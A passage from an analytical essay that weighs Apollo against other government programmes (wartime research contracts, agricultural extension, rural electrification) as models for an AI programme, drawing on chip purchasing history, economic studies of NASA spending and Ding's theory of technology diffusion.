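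The scholarships that Chessen and Martell praise owe more to Sputnik than to Apollo. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 created federal loans and fellowships for students almost three years before Kennedy proposed a Moon landing, and Congress justified them as a defence measure. Martell's mother, who graduated in 1962, had probably started her degree by the time of Kennedy's speech. Apollo mostly trained engineers on the job. Universities accounted for only 1.7% of NASA's workforce in 1965, according to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023). The workforce of NASA and its contractors shrank by nearly 90% between 1965 and 1988, so many people must have taken their skills to other employers, though it is hard to trace what they did there.

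### Who bought the first chips

Apollo's clearest contribution to industry was buying integrated circuits, which combine several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. It did not invent them, as Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had made one in 1958. In September 1960, eight months before Kennedy's speech to Congress, a California start-up called Fairchild Semiconductor produced a version better suited to mass production.

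The early integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced. Only aerospace and military buyers cared enough about size and power consumption to pay for them, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Early in 1962, Eldon Hall, who was designing Apollo's guidance computer at MIT, told an engineer to buy a large quantity and "see if they are real". Fairchild delivered 100 within days, at $43.50 each, and NASA agreed to use them, although rival computer makers objected that nobody had shown the circuits were reliable.

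*Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) reports that the Apollo guidance computer used 60% of American production of integrated circuits in 1963. NASA gives the same percentage as a share of the world's supply, which was probably similar because American companies dominated the business. Fairchild struggled to keep up until it adopted a new way of growing silicon layers, which raised the proportion of working circuits more than 25 times. MIT also inspected suppliers' factories and built the computer around a single type of circuit so that it could test that type in large numbers. Other customers could then see that the circuits worked.

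This period was short. Apollo's first computers used nearly 200,000 circuits and the second generation 800,000, but the computer company Burroughs was soon planning to buy 20 million for its commercial machines. By then the leading manufacturers had little interest in meeting Apollo's exacting requirements. Philco-Ford, which wanted to get back into the business, made most of the later circuits.

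The military was the other big customer. Texas Instruments won a contract in 1962 to design 22 circuits for the Minuteman II nuclear missile, and by 1965 the Minuteman programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command booklet from about that time, credits the Defense Department, the Air Force and industry with the technology's "birth and explosive growth". The Air Force paid Texas Instruments to develop Kilby's idea and work out how to manufacture it, but Fairchild, as the booklet acknowledges, developed its circuits without government support.

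Without Apollo, Minuteman would probably have become a large customer for chip makers a year or two later. The integrated circuit is therefore good evidence that a government can help an industry by buying an immature product, but not that a civilian programme does this better than a military one. At $20 to $30 each, the first 200,000 circuits cost $4 million to $6 million, or at most 0.03% of what Apollo cost, and the government could have bought them without going to the Moon. It could not easily help the AI industry in the same way, because AI chips and models already have eager buyers.

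### What the space race did for the economy

One industry's success does not show that Apollo's spending as a whole increased economic growth. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, the published version of their study, tested whether it did, using data on manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

Their main difficulty was that NASA chose contractors that already looked promising. A simple comparison of companies with and without contracts would credit NASA with growth that was coming anyway. They dealt with this in three steps:

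1. They read declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that a country needed to get into space. NASA's own choices could not influence this list.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies.
3. They compared the growth of those local industries with the growth of others, before and after the space race began.

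Employment, capital and output grew by 35% to 50% more in the industries that were ready for the space race. But Kantor and Whalley found no sign that the gains spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The companies got bigger without becoming noticeably more productive. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Whalley said that a general-purpose technology such as computers might have larger effects after a delay, as companies learned to use it. The effects of space spending, however, were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s.

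Each dollar NASA spent during the space race added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The estimate is sensitive to method, since Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft put the figure at $1.60, close to but still below its benchmarks of $1.80 to $2.00 for other spending.

The study probably misses some of the benefits, because it leaves out universities, NASA's own research centres, other countries and everything outside manufacturing. Because it compares counties, it would also have trouble detecting a benefit that reached all of them at about the same time, as cheaper computer chips eventually did. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* warns that any estimate of what new technical knowledge is worth depends heavily on the economic model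 behind it. Still, the evidence from Apollo is too weak to support a promise that a new Apollo will pay for itself. Kantor's explanation is that the programme "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development. Whalley advises judging a mission by how much people value completing it.

### Wartime research contracts

A secret military programme seems to have done more for American industry. Vannevar Bush's wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development spent $536 million, about a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project, on some 2,500 contracts. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on all the inventions the office funded and found that the spending led to clusters of technology companies across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because companies and skilled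 people attracted more of both.

Bush's office also ran the atomic programme until the Army took over in 1942, but it organised most of its work differently. It wrote contracts with universities and companies, paid their overheads and let the scientists manage their own research, according to *A New Endless Frontier* by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), a think tank concerned with technology and national security. The contracts covered many fields, including radar, penicillin and a fuse that set off a shell near its target.

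Much of the secrecy also ended with the war. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar and employed more than 4,000 people at its peak, published what it had learned in 28 volumes that engineers everywhere could use. Knowledge of how to make atomic weapons and their fuel stayed secret by law.

The two studies measure different things, so they cannot show that a dollar spent on wartime research did more good than a dollar spent on Apollo. Some of the growth in the new clusters may also have come at the expense of other places. But Gross and Sampat's findings do not fit a simple contrast in which the Manhattan model spreads few economic benefits and the Apollo model spreads many. Military research can start new industries if many organisations do the work and can use the results afterwards. A single guarded AGI project would not meet the first condition, and might never meet the second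 if officials thought its methods too dangerous to publish.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Chessen and Martell's economic argument relies less on Apollo than on Jeffrey Ding's work. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding challenges the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. He argues that the largest gains come decades after a general-purpose technology appears, and go to the country that spreads it most widely. What matters most is having many ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt it to local needs. Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions:

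- **Britain in the early 19th century.** France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery.
- **The United States in the late 19th century.** Germany led in chemistry. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, helped by a wide network of engineering schools.
- **Japan in the late 20th century.** Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It did not, which Ding attributes to America's faster adoption of computers and its larger supply of people trained in computer science.

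Three cases are a small sample, and each has other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful resources, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s and then an ageing population. Analysts can also identify a general-purpose technology more easily after it has spread. Even if Ding is right about economic power, a country could lead the world in using AI in its factories and still be vulnerable to a rival's cyberattacks.

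AI could also differ from this pattern. People had to adapt past technologies, which is why skilled workers mattered so much. An AI that could do an engineer's job could help a company install and use that AI, so a country with few engineers might catch up quickly. Ding's theory fits the AI of 2026 better than it fits AGI, and it fits superintelligence least well.

### Better precedents than Apollo

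If Ding is right, Apollo is a strange model for an AI programme. NASA was the only customer for the lunar module and stopped using it after the last landing. Apollo's engineers had no reason to make their spacecraft cheap or easy for others to operate, whereas most users of AGI would be outside government.

Two older programmes are closer to what Chessen and Martell want. One is the agricultural extension service, which they use as a model for their advice offices. It became a national system in 1914, with federal, state and local governments sharing the cost of agents who visited farmers and demonstrated new methods, often on the farmers' own land. The agents could pass on what the state universities discovered and report back on what failed in the field.

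Rural electrification started with a technology already 50 years old. In the mid-1930s most city homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did, because private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. From 1935 the Rural Electrification Administration made low-interest loans, mostly to cooperatives set up by farmers. It also financed household wiring and appliances, and sent out travelling shows to demonstrate the appliances. By the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had power.

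| | Apollo | Agricultural extension | Rural electrification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | NASA | Farmers | Farm households |
| What public money bought | Spacecraft and launches | Advice and demonstrations | Loans for lines, wiring and appliances |
| Measure of success | A Moon landing | Better farming, hard to attribute | Share of farms with power |

Neither precedent is perfect. Hybrid corn spread across Iowa in about a decade, but farmers learned about it from seed salesmen and neighbours as well as from agents, so it is hard to say how much the service achieved. The service also tended to help larger and wealthier farms most, and an AI programme intended to bring broad benefits could do the same. Electricity was easier to spread than AI will be, because every farm needed much the same wires, whereas a dental practice and a machine shop need different things from an AI system.

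### Invention or diffusion

Whether the government should spend on inventing better AI or on spreading existing AI depends on whether the country is held back more by the technology's limits or by slow adoption. By some measures AI is spreading quickly. ChatGPT is only four years old, and more than half of the Americans in Verasight's June 2026 survey were using AI every week. Four years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, far fewer than one farm in ten had electricity.

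Using a new technology does not by itself raise productivity, though. The economic historian Paul David showed that factories gained little from electricity at first, because many simply replaced a steam engine with one large motor that drove the same belts and shafts. The big gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be at the same early stage.

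Diffusion therefore seems to be the tighter bottleneck for existing models, especially if adopting them means reorganising work and not just opening an account. SCSP notes that industry now holds the frontier tools, so the government's old role of paying for discoveries that companies then apply no longer fits AI well. Stine reports that some energy experts thought regulation and financial incentives did more to drive adoption by companies than new technology did. For AI, such measures could include clear rules on liability when a system makes a mistake, or help for small companies that cannot afford to experiment.

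Better models would also help the technology spread. Fewer than half of the people in the Verasight survey trusted AI tools to be accurate, and a business that has to check every answer saves less time. Some obstacles to using AI are therefore technical problems that research could solve.

But AI research and the use of AI compete for the same chips, so a crash programme that pooled chips for one enormous training run would slow the spread of today's AI in order to reach AGI sooner. On Ding's theory, the country could lose more from the slower spread than it gained from having AGI earlier.

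### What makes a moonshot succeed

The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, held an event on why some ambitious government programmes work. In *The Science of Moonshots*, Mohsin (2026) concludes from it that such programmes need a goal anyone can recognise, a credible way to reach it, leaders with the authority to take risks, and researchers who check from the start whether the programme is working.

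Mohsin contrasts the Human Genome Project with Europe's Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate an entire human brain on a computer. The brain project advanced neuroscience but ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without producing that simulation. Critics had warned that the necessary technology was far from ready.

Critics said much the same about the genome project, however, because the sequencing methods of the time were far too slow. Mohsin's test would not clearly have distinguished it from an AGI programme at the start. The more useful difference is that the genome project made better sequencing its first task, so its managers could see whether the methods were improving enough. An AGI programme could not track its progress in this way, because nobody can yet list what is missing.

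A programme to spread AI would pass the test more easily. Participants proposed a moonshot to make all federally funded science publicly accessible and readable by AI within ten years. Officials could check whether that goal had been met, and engineers broadly know how to reach it. Mohsin's advice about evaluation would also be easy to follow. If Congress funded local AI advice offices, it could open them in some counties a year or two before others and compare how small businesses fared. Nobody planned for such an evaluation of the space race in 1961, so Kantor and Whalley needed CIA files and decades of old patents to make a similar comparison.
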